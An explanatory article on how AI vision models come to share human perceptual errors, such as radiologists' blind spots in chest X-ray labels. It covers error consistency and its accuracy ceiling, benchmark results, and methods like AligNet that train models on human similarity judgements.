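# Human-like perception in AI and the human blind spots it copies

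## What it means for a model to see or judge like a human

An AI model is human-like to the extent that it matches people in what it treats as similar, in the answers it gives, or in the mistakes it makes. Researchers in machine learning, cognitive science and neuroscience measure that match and often try to increase it, partly because human vision copes well with unfamiliar inputs and partly because people have to work with the systems. But human judgement also contains errors, and a model that learns from people can learn those too.

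For example, developers who want a model to find lung nodules (small round growths, some of them cancers) on chest X-rays need thousands of images, each labelled "nodule" or "clear". The cheapest source of labels is the readings that radiologists have already made. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes one program, the CheXpert labeller, that converts the free text of radiologists' reports into labels for 14 common findings. Training then adjusts the model until its output matches the labels.

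Suppose a radiologist overlooks a nodule at the very top of the lung, behind the collarbone. *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* lists this area among what radiologists call the "blind spots" of the chest, along with the area around the aorta and the bones, and attributes 7% of diagnostic errors in radiology to such blind spots. The image goes into the training set labelled "clear", and training corrects the model whenever it leans towards "nodule". After enough images like this one, the model finds and misses the same nodules as radiologists do. If the test labels come from the same source, each inherited miss counts as a correct answer.

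Isaksen, Nørregaard and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating artificial intelligence-enabled medical tests in cardiology* that a model that learns from experts' labels will mimic those particular experts, including their systematic errors. They make an exception for mistakes that are rare, complex and spurious, which the model may be unable to reproduce because they follow no pattern it could learn.

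Such a model can miss a finding without copying a human oversight. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* describes how radiologists sometimes see a finding but leave it out of the report because it has no bearing on the patient's immediate problem. The label is then wrong. Nodules at the top of the lung are also physically hard to see. *The diagnostic performance and clinical value of deep learning-based nodule detection system* (You, Park and colleagues, 2023) points to overlapping structures and to parts of the lung that X-rays penetrate poorly. A model could struggle there even with perfect labels. So when a model and a radiologist miss the same nodule, that alone does not show why the model missed it.

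### Similar insides, same answers, same mistakes

A neural network turns each image into a long list of numbers, its internal representation of that image. The network treats two images as similar when their lists are close together. Researchers can't read such a list directly from a person's brain, so they ask people how alike two pictures look, or which of three is the odd one out, and use the answers to infer how close the pictures are in people's mental representations. Representational alignment is the degree to which a model and people treat the same things as similar.

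Likeness in answers is simpler to define. It is how often the model and the person give the same reply over some set of cases. Likeness in mistakes needs more care, since two good judges agree most of the time by both being right. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) shows that two judges who are each right on 95% of cases must both be right on at least 90% of them, even if they never get the same case wrong. Error consistency, measured with Cohen's kappa (κ), accounts for this. It takes how often two judges are both right or both wrong, and corrects for the agreement expected by chance at their levels of accuracy.

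A hypothetical radiologist reads 100 chest X-rays. She gets 95 right and overlooks five nodules behind the collarbone. Three hypothetical models read the same images.

Model A also gets 95 right, but it finds all the nodules behind the collarbone and misses five near the diaphragm. It gives the same answer as she does on 90 of the 100 images and makes none of her mistakes.

Model B gives the same answer as she does on all 100, including her five misses. But its internal representation doesn't match hers. It groups images by fine-grained texture, and would put together two X-rays that she would never think of as alike.

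Model C has a representation like hers and ranks the 100 images in the same order, from least to most suspicious. But its threshold for reporting a nodule is lower, so it catches the five she overlooked and raises 20 false alarms on images she correctly called clear. Their answers therefore differ on a quarter of the images, and they have no mistakes in common.

When a task allows more than two answers, a human and a model can both be wrong about the same case but give different answers. For example, a radiologist might call a nodule a scar while a model calls it a rib fracture. Error consistency counts this as agreement because it records only whether each answer is right or wrong.

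Model B is less contrived than it may look, because different processes can produce the same output. Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, give the example of quicksort and bubblesort, which work quite differently but return the same sorted list. If two systems use the same fixed rule to turn representations into answers, identical representations do guarantee identical answers, so Model C needed its own cut-off to give different answers from the radiologist. Real systems rarely have identical representations or the same rule, and Sucholutsky and colleagues conclude that representational alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient for matching outputs.

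"Human-like" on its own is a poor description of a model. *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (2024) treats alignment with human perception as having several dimensions. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) point out that a correct answer from a model that reads charts does not show that it grouped the marks on the page as a human reader would.

### Errors that cancel and errors that stay

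People share some mistakes and differ in others. The table shows five radiologists' readings of four invented cases, with a cross at each wrong reading.

| Case | Truth | A | B | C | D | E | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large nodule in mid-lung | nodule | nodule | nodule | nodule | nodule | nodule | nodule |
| Blood vessel seen end-on | clear | clear | nodule ✗ | clear | clear | clear | clear |
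| Small nodule crossing a rib | nodule | nodule | nodule | nodule | clear ✗ | clear ✗ | nodule |
| Nodule behind the collarbone | nodule | clear ✗ | clear ✗ | clear ✗ | nodule | clear ✗ | clear ✗ |

The radiologists make seven errors in 20 readings, and a majority vote removes three of them. B's false alarm over the blood vessel and the two misses at the rib are individual errors, meaning mistakes that vary from person to person or from occasion to occasion and cancel when many judgements are averaged. B might well read the same vessel correctly on another day.

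In the collarbone row, however, four out of five radiologists miss the nodule, so the vote gives the wrong answer even though D is right. This is a shared error, a mistake that most people make on the same case, so averaging does not remove it. Asking another 50 radiologists of the same kind would only strengthen the wrong verdict. When a whole kind of case produces shared errors, as nodules behind the collarbone do in this example, it is a blind spot.

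Whether an error counts as individual or shared depends on whose judgements are averaged. A pathologist who habitually grades tumours too severely, when colleagues do not, is making an individual error relative to the profession. But if that pathologist labels the entire training set, the habit affects every label and no other expert's grades offset it. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management* warns of this bias and recommends labels from several experts. Adding experts helps offset habits that differ between them, but not oversights shared by the whole profession. *Key Technology Considerations* notes that majority votes, like single readers, may miss findings that are difficult and critical.

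### Who says what is true

Real datasets often lack the table's "Truth" column. Ground truth ordinarily means information that objective evidence has shown to be true, but in AI it means the labels developers use to train and check a model, whatever their origin. In *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023) tell managers to ask where those labels came from. In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, an earlier field study at an American hospital, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) quote a radiologist on the standard the department had to rely on: "is the radiologist right? We don't know!"

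If developers use the majority column of the table as their ground truth, a model that copies the majority scores four out of four. A model that gets every case right, including the collarbone nodule, scores three, so the more accurate model ranks lower.

Claims of superhuman accuracy raise the same difficulty. A model is superhuman on a task if it is right more often than people are. Being right cannot just mean agreeing with people, because then no model could beat the people who supplied the labels. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) distinguishes agreement between annotators from "oracle accuracy", which is how often a person or model gives the true label, even though that label may be unobservable. Calling a model superhuman requires an estimate of oracle accuracy for both the people and the model.

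Medicine and other fields use both expert labels, which record what a human expert judged, and outcome labels, which record what somebody later measured or what happened. Among the tools that the American hospital evaluated, a chest X-ray tool had learned from four radiologists' diagnoses and a mammogram tool from biopsy results. Outcome labels also have flaws. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) stress in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* that health data measure both the patient's condition and the result imperfectly.

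Behavioural cloning resembles training on expert labels but is used for tasks that involve action. It trains a model to predict and reproduce what people did in each situation. The data are pairs (*s*, *a*), where *s* is the state a person faced and *a* is the action they took. From these pairs the model learns a policy, which is a rule that assigns to each state an action or a probability for each possible action. The basic method does not check whether *a* was a good idea. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) say in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* that imitation does not in general aim to surpass the expert, although some variants try to correct for poor demonstrations. Reading an X-ray is the simplest case, with the image as the state and the verdict as the action. Driving and chess are harder because each action changes the next state, so a small mistake can lead the model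 into situations that its human examples did not cover.

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis also observe that some tasks require the learner to follow the expert's exact path, while others allow a different path to a similar result. Designers can therefore choose a human-process target, where the model should reach its answers as people do, or an endorsed-outcome target, where it should produce results that people would accept if well informed, however it reaches them. The four radiologists who called the collarbone image clear would presumably withdraw that reading if they saw a biopsy report, so copying it serves the process target but not the outcome target. Which target a designer should prefer depends on the task.

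### Why anyone wants a human-like model

Given all this, a designer might decide to avoid human judgement wherever a measured outcome is available. There are decent reasons not to.

One is robustness, the ability to keep working when inputs change. *Monkey upload* observes that convolutional networks, a common design for image models, lack human vision's adaptability to novel inputs, which is worrying for systems that must operate safely in messy surroundings. The hope is that a model which organises images as primates do will inherit some of that adaptability. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* presents human-aligned representations as a way to learn new categories from very few examples. Both projects concern similarity in internal representations, and neither needs a model that repeats people's wrong answers.

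A model's mistakes do seem to need to resemble human ones if people are to predict them. Isaksen and colleagues describe a kind of failure in which a model reads a heart trace as normal although it plainly shows ventricular fibrillation, a lethal rhythm. No cardiologist would think to guard against that. A model that made mistakes only where doctors do would be easier to supervise, at least on cases that doctors know are hard. It would be no easier to supervise in a blind spot, because the doctor supervising it would see no reason to check its answer.

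Coordinating with people requires a different kind of human-likeness. Sucholutsky and colleagues give the example of a coffee-making robot, which has to represent what its user cares about, such as which way up the cup is and how close it comes to obstacles. In traffic or a team game, a model must also anticipate what people will do, including their weaker moves. For this purpose, designers sometimes build a model of human choices and use it as an anchor policy, penalizing a stronger system for departing from it.

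In other tasks, human perception is itself the standard. Athreya and Malladi note that vision models now recommend colours for charts and screen designs for human viewers. If most readers cannot tell two shades of green in a chart apart, the chart is bad, and a model that easily distinguishes them will misjudge it. The model needs to reproduce a human limitation that would count as a blind spot in an X-ray reader.

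These wishes can conflict within a single product. A hospital may want an X-ray model that its radiologists can predict, but also one that offers complementarity, meaning that the radiologist and the model together do better than either would alone. If the model misses the same five nodules as the radiologist, it doesn't help with those five. Sucholutsky and colleagues mention that engineers who combine several models sometimes try to reduce the alignment between them for this reason. Whether human-likeness is worth having therefore depends on which human errors come with these benefits and whether designers can leave them out, and experiments have to settle both.

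## Measuring shared mistakes, and the limit that accuracy sets

To find out whether a model has picked up human mistakes, researchers first have to measure how often it goes wrong on the same cases as people. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency for comparing people with neural networks. They took Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement from 1960, and applied it to whether each answer was right:

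κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of cases that both judges get right or both get wrong. Chance agreement is the share to expect if their mistakes fall independently of each other. With a_h for human accuracy and a_m for model accuracy,

chance agreement = a_h × a_m + (1 − a_h) × (1 − a_m)

A κ of 1 means the two judges err on exactly the same cases, a κ of 0 means their mistakes overlap only as much as chance would produce, and a negative κ means they overlap less than that.

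The radiologist and Model A from the first section were each right on 95 of 100 X-rays and had no mistakes in common, so their observed agreement was 0.90. Chance agreement at those accuracies is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so κ is about −0.05. Model B, which repeated all five of her misses, has a κ of 1.

The name "error consistency" is a little odd for a measure that also counts correct answers. Geirhos and colleagues defend it by arguing that when both judges are accurate, their few errors provide most of the information about how each works.

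### Why an accurate model cannot score high

κ still depends on accuracy, even though it corrects for chance. Suppose a person recognises 72 of 100 distorted photographs and a model recognises 95. With those scores, κ is highest when all five of the model's mistakes fall on photographs that the person also got wrong. Both are then right on 72 photographs and both are wrong on five, so observed agreement is 0.77. Chance agreement is 0.72 × 0.95 + 0.28 × 0.05 = 0.698. The highest possible κ is therefore (0.77 − 0.698) / (1 − 0.698), or about 0.24.

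For any model at least as accurate as the person, the same reasoning gives a ceiling:

highest possible κ = 2 × a_h × (1 − a_m) / (a_h + a_m − 2 × a_h × a_m)

Against a person who is right 72% of the time, the ceiling on κ is 1 for a model of equal accuracy, 0.78 for a model at 80%, 0.44 at 90%, 0.05 at 99% and 0 for a perfect model. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that a judge who makes no mistakes has a κ of 0 with any fallible judge. If both are perfect, κ is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

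Athreya and Malladi rewrite the formula so that the numerator is twice the covariance between whether the model gets an image right and the share of people who get it right. So κ measures whether the model tends to get wrong the same images that people do. If a model gets every image right, its correctness doesn't vary, so the covariance is zero.

A low κ can therefore mean that a model's mistakes are unlike ours, or just that it makes very few.

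Klein and colleagues also interpret κ as the fraction of images on which a model copies whether a person was right or wrong. This assumes that the model and the person are equally accurate, that the copied images are picked at random, and that the model succeeds or fails independently on the rest. When the accuracies differ, κ is the copied fraction multiplied by a factor that depends on the mismatch. The factor disappears if people get exactly half of the images right, so Klein and colleagues recommend choosing images of that difficulty. This makes κ easier to interpret but doesn't remove the ceiling. A model that is right 95% of the time still can't score above 0.10 when compared with people who are right half the time.

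### The model-vs-human benchmark

Most published values of κ for vision models come from one benchmark, model-vs-human, which *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* introduced in 2021. It has 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes, and photographs with added noise or reduced contrast. Ninety people gave 85,120 responses in a darkened laboratory. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then a patch of noise, and then chose one of 16 categories such as "dog" or "chair". A model classifies the same pictures, and its overall κ is an average over observers, distortion strengths and types of distortion.

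In the original comparison of 52 models, a model's accuracy predicted its κ almost perfectly on the five sets where people recognised more than the models did. On the other twelve, where the best models were ahead of people, more accurate models shared no more of the human errors. The ceiling on κ would alone produce something like this. As a model that trails people improves, its accuracy gets closer to theirs and its ceiling rises, but once it is ahead of them, each further gain widens the gap and lowers the ceiling. Klein and colleagues found that in many of the benchmark's conditions the accuracies were so far apart that κ had to be low.

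They also found κ to be noisy. They resampled the benchmark's responses 10,000 times and recalculated every model's score. The main conclusion, that people share more errors with one another than with models, held up, but every model's 95% interval overlapped its neighbours' intervals. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by their resemblance to the brain and to human behaviour, any of the top ten could have been second on this measure. In their simulations, the 95% interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 images, which is roughly the size of the gap between people and machines. Klein and colleagues advise using at least 1,000 images, at a difficulty where accuracy is near 75% and never above 90%.

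### Blurring the model's input

Until recently, the model with the most human-like errors on the benchmark was Imagen, a text-to-image model. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reported this result, which Imagen achieved without ever being trained to classify anything. One possible explanation was that learning to generate images makes a model's perception more human-like.

Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) found a more mundane explanation in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*. Imagen shrinks its input to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. They also removed fine detail from the input to a version of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions from the web, without retraining it.

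| | κ with people | Accuracy | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| CLIP, original images | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| CLIP, images shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| CLIP, images blurred | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.96 |

Tests of shape bias use pictures that combine the outline of one object with the surface texture of another. Shape bias is the share of decisions that match the outline, out of those that match either the outline or the texture.

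Blurring raised κ from 0.28 to 0.37, which halved the gap between the previous record and the human–human figure of 0.43, but it also lowered accuracy by six percentage points. κ fell again with stronger blurring. Almost all the other models that Wolff and colleagues tried improved in the same way.

Blur should help because human eyes also lose fine detail, and they lose more of it at a glance. Vision scientists describe this with the contrast sensitivity function, which records how faint stripes of different widths can be before people stop seeing them. People are most sensitive to stripes of medium width when they have unlimited time, but their sensitivity shifts towards broader stripes when they have only 200 milliseconds. The blur that best approximates the human curve at 200 milliseconds has a width of about 2.5 pixels, the same width that gave the highest κ.

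Wolff and colleagues may have picked this width because it scored well on the benchmark, but they also obtained a κ of 0.365 when they used the human curve itself, based on measurements published in 1979, as the filter. This is better evidence than the 0.38 they reached by training a filter on the benchmark's own images and human responses, because they held back no images for testing.

Blurring brought CLIP's accuracy down to exactly the human level, so some of the gain in κ could come from the matched accuracy alone. That is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because Imagen has nearly the same accuracy as the blurred CLIP but a clearly lower κ. At the overall accuracies in the table, the unblurred model could also have reached a κ of about 0.84, but it scored only 0.28. This check is rough because the accuracy mismatch is larger in some conditions than in others, but the gains appeared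 across the different kinds of distortion.

Wolff and colleagues then computed the best scores any model could achieve on the benchmark. For each number of correct answers, they worked out which images an ideal model should get right to maximise its average κ with the observers. The highest possible average κ is 0.674, at 67% accuracy. As accuracy approaches 100%, κ falls to zero.

A model could agree with people better than they agree with one another, because each person makes individual errors that lower their κ with everyone else. The ideal model makes only the errors that people share.

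Existing models are well below this frontier, so in principle a model could become both more accurate and more human-like in its mistakes. It would have to trade one for the other only once it reached the frontier.

### Does superhuman accuracy need non-human features?

Wolff and colleagues believe the arithmetic doesn't fully explain the trade-off. A machine with superhuman accuracy, they write, "is bound to use features that humans do not use". They don't test this claim, and it doesn't follow from the behaviour of κ.

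The five radiologists in the first section give a small counterexample. Their individual readings were right 13 times out of 20, or 65%, while their majority vote was right in three of the four cases. The vote beat the average radiologist using only their judgements. A model could likewise outperform the average person by using the same visual cues with fewer slips. The claim is more plausible for shared errors, because using the same cues more reliably would only repeat the mistake. Even for shared errors, a different threshold may be enough, as it was for Model C.

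*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) appears to support the claim. It introduces six artificial distortions that were unlikely to appear in models' training data, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures. Nineteen people and 58 vision models classified the distorted images. The best models matched the best person on three distortions and far outperformed that person on the other three. Yet κ between models and people ranged only from 0 to 0.4, no higher than for older models on older images. Li and colleagues conclude that the models succeed through "super-human strategies", which probably include using background pixels.

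They may be right, but κ cannot establish that, because they did not adjust for the difference in accuracy. If a person gets half of the images right and a model gets 90% right, κ cannot exceed 0.2, whatever strategy the model uses.

Better evidence comes from measures that don't depend on errors. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared which parts of an image matter to people and to 84 networks, and how each uses them. More accurate networks relied on features that were less human-like. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that the most accurate network, with 85.8% accuracy, had only 22% alignment with human maps of important features, the same as a network with 63% accuracy. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) found a similar trend for perceptual similarity, with larger models and longer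 training improving classification but reducing the match with human perception.

The trend is real, at least among networks trained in the usual way, but it doesn't seem inevitable. Fel and colleagues also trained networks to rely more on the features people use, which improved both accuracy and alignment. They did not show that both can keep improving indefinitely as accuracy rises beyond the human level.

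Athreya and Malladi have the most direct evidence on errors. They studied Gestalt grouping, the way people organise separate marks into wholes, and one of their four tasks provides both an accuracy and a κ. In this task, 45 models named the objects in 80 black silhouettes, and their answers were compared with existing responses from ten people. The average person was right on 71.9% of the silhouettes, and pairs of people had an average κ of 0.489. Thirty-four models were more accurate than people, but only four of those matched the human–human κ. In 37% of model pairs, the more accurate model had the lower κ.

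| Model | Accuracy | κ with people | Ceiling on κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.762 | 0.218 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.762 | 0.510 | 0.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.775 | 0.589 | 0.85 |
| SigLIP-B/16 | 0.838 | 0.365 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.851 | 0.493 | 0.62 |

The last column applies the ceiling formula to one person of average accuracy. The real ceiling is somewhat lower when the comparison is with ten people who disagree with each other.

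ViT-B/16 and GPT-5.5 have identical accuracy and very different κ, so accuracy can't explain the difference. GPT-5.4 Pro was the most accurate of all 45 models and still shared as many errors with people as people share with one another, so greater accuracy doesn't always make mistakes less human. Athreya and Malladi conclude that some training recipes improve both accuracy and the overlap with human errors. They can't say which ingredient is responsible, and the overlap doesn't reliably carry over from one release to the next. Claude Opus 4.7 was more accurate than Opus 4.6, but its κ was only 0.329.

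These figures come from only eighty images, far fewer than the thousand that Klein and colleagues recommend, so 0.493 is indistinguishable from 0.489, and noise alone would reorder part of the ranking. Making the same mistakes as people also doesn't prove that a model uses the same features. Still, the silhouette results are evidence against a strong version of the claim, at least for models moderately better than people. For a model at 99% accuracy, κ can vary so little that it could neither support nor refute the claim.

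### Mild and severe distortion

An average κ also doesn't show how hard the images were. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) sorted the distortions in the existing model-vs-human data by how much they reduced human accuracy. The four resulting groups were nearly normal images, mild distortion, severe distortion, and images so damaged that people were guessing.

Error consistency ignores which wrong answer each judge gave, so they added a second measure, misclassification agreement. It uses only the images that both judges got wrong and measures how often both chose the same wrong label, again corrected for chance.

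Under mild distortion, people tended to fail on the same images and often gave the same wrong answer, as if the picture suggested it. Under severe distortion, errors became more individual: people overlapped less in which images they missed, and their agreement on the wrong label fell even faster.

The ranking of 31 models also changed with the severity of the distortion. Under mild distortion, the errors of convolutional networks were more human-like than those of vision transformers, a newer design that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another, but under severe distortion the order was reversed. Models trained on both images and language did well at both levels. Some of the reversal could come from the way κ is calculated, since convolutional networks are inaccurate on heavily blurred images, and κ is limited when a model is much less accurate than people, just as it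 is when the model is more accurate. But the networks' misclassification agreement, which leaves out images that only one side got wrong, was also very low under severe distortion, so the difference is probably real.

No model in this study came close to the level of agreement between humans. This doesn't contradict the silhouette results, because Xu and colleagues didn't test any of the commercial models that reached the human level there.

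### Mistakes made at a glance

All the human errors in the model-vs-human benchmark come from people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The short display and the noise after it were chosen to limit the feedback processing that the brain does when it has more time, which makes the comparison with networks that process an image in a single pass fairer. But *Partial success* acknowledges that people might do better with longer to look. The silhouette responses came from the same kind of brief display, so the 34 models that beat people on silhouettes were compared with people who had only glimpsed each image.

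With longer viewing, people would make fewer mistakes, which brings back the problem of the ceiling, and they would also make different ones. Wolff and colleagues point out that people would move their eyes several times, and that lapses of attention and slips of the hand would account for more of the remaining errors. For these reasons, they did not test longer displays. Li and colleagues gave people 2.5 seconds per image, but they used different pictures, so their results don't isolate the effect of time.

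The blurred CLIP model therefore shares more of the mistakes that people make at a glance, and people might correct many of these on a second look. A radiologist who misses a nodule behind the collarbone has usually looked at the scan for much longer than 200 milliseconds. Testing whether a model shares that kind of blind spot requires images that people still get wrong even with time to look properly.

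## Training vision models on human judgements of similarity

The models compared so far became more or less human-like as a side effect of how their developers built them. Researchers can also train models directly to be human-like. They usually collect human judgements about which things are alike and adjust the model's representation until it groups those things the same way.

Much of this work uses the odd-one-out task, in which a person picks the odd one out of three pictures and so shows which two they find most alike. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, give the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely more on features such as background colour and texture.

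The public THINGS dataset contains 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people, who were shown three photographs at a time and picked the odd one out. The photographs show 1,854 kinds of object, with one photograph of each. Guessing would match a third of the answers, and even an ideal model would match only about two thirds, because people often disagree with each other.

### How a direct fit erases fine distinctions

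The simplest way to use THINGS is to leave the model unchanged and apply a linear transformation to its representation, stretching some directions and shrinking others until its similarities match the human answers. However, three objects picked at random from 1,854 are nearly always very different. The answers therefore show that a dog is more like a cat than like a truck, but they contain almost no information about how a terrier differs from a spaniel.

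Suppose a model represents each picture with two numbers. The first separates animals from vehicles and the second separates breeds of dog. A terrier is at (1, 0.5), a spaniel at (1, −0.5) and a truck at (−1, 0). To get the similarity of two pictures, multiply their first numbers together, multiply their second numbers together, and add the results. The two dogs have a similarity of 0.75, and each dog has a similarity of −1 with the truck. A standard formula, the softmax, turns these into the probability that the dogs are the most similar pair:

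P(dogs most alike) = e^0.75 / (e^0.75 + e^−1 + e^−1) ≈ 0.74

Nearly everyone would pick the truck as the odd one out, so training is meant to raise the probability that the model assigns to that choice. Doubling the first number raises it to 0.9991 if the second is left alone and to 0.9993 if the second is set to zero. Setting the second number to zero fits the human answers very slightly better, but it makes the terrier and the spaniel identical.

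Real transformations are less drastic, but naive ones still make models worse at other tasks. Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues designed gLocal in 2023 to prevent this. It fits the human answers about broad categories, and uses a second set of images to check that each image keeps roughly the same nearest neighbours. The resulting model matches human judgements slightly less closely than one transformed without that check, but it does better on other tasks.

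Lampinen and Greff explain that when a powerful model is fully retrained on THINGS, it quickly overfits to so few photographs and forgets many of its earlier skills. The supplement to *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* reports retraining two models this way with many training settings. In almost every case, the retrained model was worse than the original at recognising new categories.

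### AligNet

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler and colleagues introduce AligNet, a method that gets around the shortage of images by having a model produce most of the similarity judgements.

The method starts with a teacher, a large model called SigLIP-So400m that was trained to match images with captions. The researchers froze its weights and fitted a linear transformation of its representations to human choices in the THINGS dataset. A penalty kept the transformation close to uniform scaling, which preserves each image's nearest neighbours. Because one person's choice doesn't show how close the decision was, the researchers first used a statistical model to estimate the probability of people choosing each of the three options, then fitted the transformation to those probabilities. The teacher's agreement with human answers rose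 from 44% to 62%.

The researchers then used the teacher's representation to sort about 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, into 500 clusters. They drew ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another. In place of human participants, the teacher estimated how likely each pair was to be the most alike. Models trained on random triplets did substantially worse.

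Finally, the researchers fine-tuned other vision models, the students, on these judgements. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further. The objective was

loss = mismatch with the teacher's probabilities + λ × (distance from the student's original weights)²

The second term limits how much the student can forget, and λ sets how strict that limit is. The students trained on the teacher's estimates of human judgement rather than directly on human answers, so they also copied any errors in those estimates.

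To test the student models, the researchers collected new odd-one-out answers from 473 people. They compared each model's answers with the majority answer, and each person's answers with the majority answer among the other people who saw the same triplet.

| Images in the triplet | Models before | Models after | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 35–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| All from one category | 41–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
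| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | 93–94% | 89% |

Individual people's errors lower the human figure, which is how the models could beat it in two of the rows. The largest gain was on triplets from three different categories, the kind that THINGS mostly contains. The students' uncertainty also became more human-like. On those triplets, its correlation with the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

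The students also improved on ordinary vision tasks. In one-shot learning, where a model learns each category from a single labelled example, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. One model, DINOv2, became 2.7 times as accurate on a dataset of pet breeds. All the students did better on BREEDS, a set of tests in which a model might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and then have to recognise poodles. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that models tend to get wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

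### How much of the gain comes from people

Some of this improvement could come from copying a strong teacher, whether or not the teacher is human-like. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested this by repeating the procedure with the original SigLIP model as the teacher, so that it used no human judgements.

The students kept most of their gains in one-shot learning. Human judgements added a small but fairly consistent improvement across models and datasets. The main few-shot result is therefore mainly evidence that copying a good model on well-chosen triplets helps, and only secondarily evidence that human-likeness does.

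Agreement with people depended much more on the human data. On triplets from three different categories, a standard image classifier's agreement rose from 36% to 56% with the unaligned teacher and to 68% with the aligned one. DINOv2's fell from 57% to 49% with the unaligned teacher but rose to 69% with the aligned one. When 49 people rated the pairs of images on which the two kinds of student disagreed most, their ratings correlated at 0.64 with the human-aligned student's similarities and at −0.12 with the other student's. Because the instructions told people to ignore superficial visual features, this result supports AligNet as a model of judgements about meaning more than of everything people notice.

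Human judgements may contribute more when test images come from unfamiliar subgroups. Some student models outperformed their teacher on one of the BREEDS tests, and even the teacher improved when the researchers fine-tuned it on AligNet. Muttenthaler and colleagues treat these results as suggestive evidence for this.

Stronger models gained less. Across several variants of ImageNet, the average improvement was 2.6 percentage points, but the SigLIP students became slightly worse on corrupted images and artistic renditions. The newer SigLIP2 barely changed or got worse on these variants. It is therefore unclear how much today's best vision models would benefit.

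### Different judgements help different tasks

AligNet trains models on one kind of similarity, mostly about what objects are. Earlier projects used other human data. The neural harmonizer, a 2022 training method by Fel and colleagues, used people's judgements of which parts of an image matter. DreamSim, from 2023, used judgements of overall appearance. Its dataset, NIGHTS, has 20,000 triplets of computer-generated images that have roughly the same content but differ in pose, layout, colour or number of objects. People chose which of two variants looked more like a reference image, and the dataset includes only triplets on which all the raters agreed.

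In 2024, researchers fine-tuned CLIP, DINO and several other models on NIGHTS to see how it would affect their performance on other tasks. The fine-tuned models counted objects better in 35 of 36 comparisons, estimated depth better in 27 of 36, and marked out objects better in 16 of 20. They were also better at matching a customer's photograph of a piece of clothing to the same item in a shop's catalogue.

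But they were mostly worse at classifying ordinary photographs. One likely reason is that training on NIGHTS rewards a model for grouping images that look alike, while a classifier may have to separate two birds that look almost the same. More training didn't always help, as performance on the clothing task rose at first but declined after about 1,000 steps. When the researchers used the same number of THINGS triplets instead, performance fell on most tasks. The AligNet team had a similar experience when it trained directly on THINGS. AligNet started from the same human answers, so the problem seems to lie at least partly in how those attempts used them.

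*Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (Rajabi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), a later comparison by another group, also favoured DreamSim. It used recordings from electrodes on the scalp to work out which of 200 pictures a person had just seen for a tenth of a second. The system identified 21% of the pictures with DINOv2 as its image model, and 42% with the version of DINOv2 trained on NIGHTS. gLocal and the harmonizer performed about as well as unaligned models. Rajabi and colleagues suggest that such brief recordings mainly reflect shape, orientation and colour, which NIGHTS captures better. The gains were much smaller, and sometimes absent, when the system had to decode signals from a person it had not trained on. The test also favours human-like models almost by design, because it is based on human brain responses.

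Human-likeness may also make a model easier for people to interpret, but again this depends on the kind of human-likeness. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found that interpretability correlated strongly with agreement with people's coarse similarity judgements. It found no significant correlation between interpretability and the overlap between the image regions that models and people rely on. This is only weak evidence that there is no relationship, since even a correlation of 0.30 had a p-value of 0.56.

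### Training for accuracy can reduce alignment

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* found that larger models and longer training reduced the match with human perception. This suggests that training for accuracy may not produce human-like representations, even though they help with many tasks. The study measured how far a model's representation moved when an image was distorted, and compared this with people's ratings of how bad the distortion looked. It used 25 photographs with 24 kinds of distortion at five strengths, and models from a collection of more than 50,000 vision transformers trained in different ways.

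Stronger data augmentation, which alters the training images to add variety, also reduced the match. So did regularisation, a family of methods for preventing overfitting. Developers use both to make classifiers more accurate. Adding more varied images made little difference when the total number of images seen stayed the same. Kumar and colleagues reported in 2022 that better classifiers could be worse at judging perceptual similarity.

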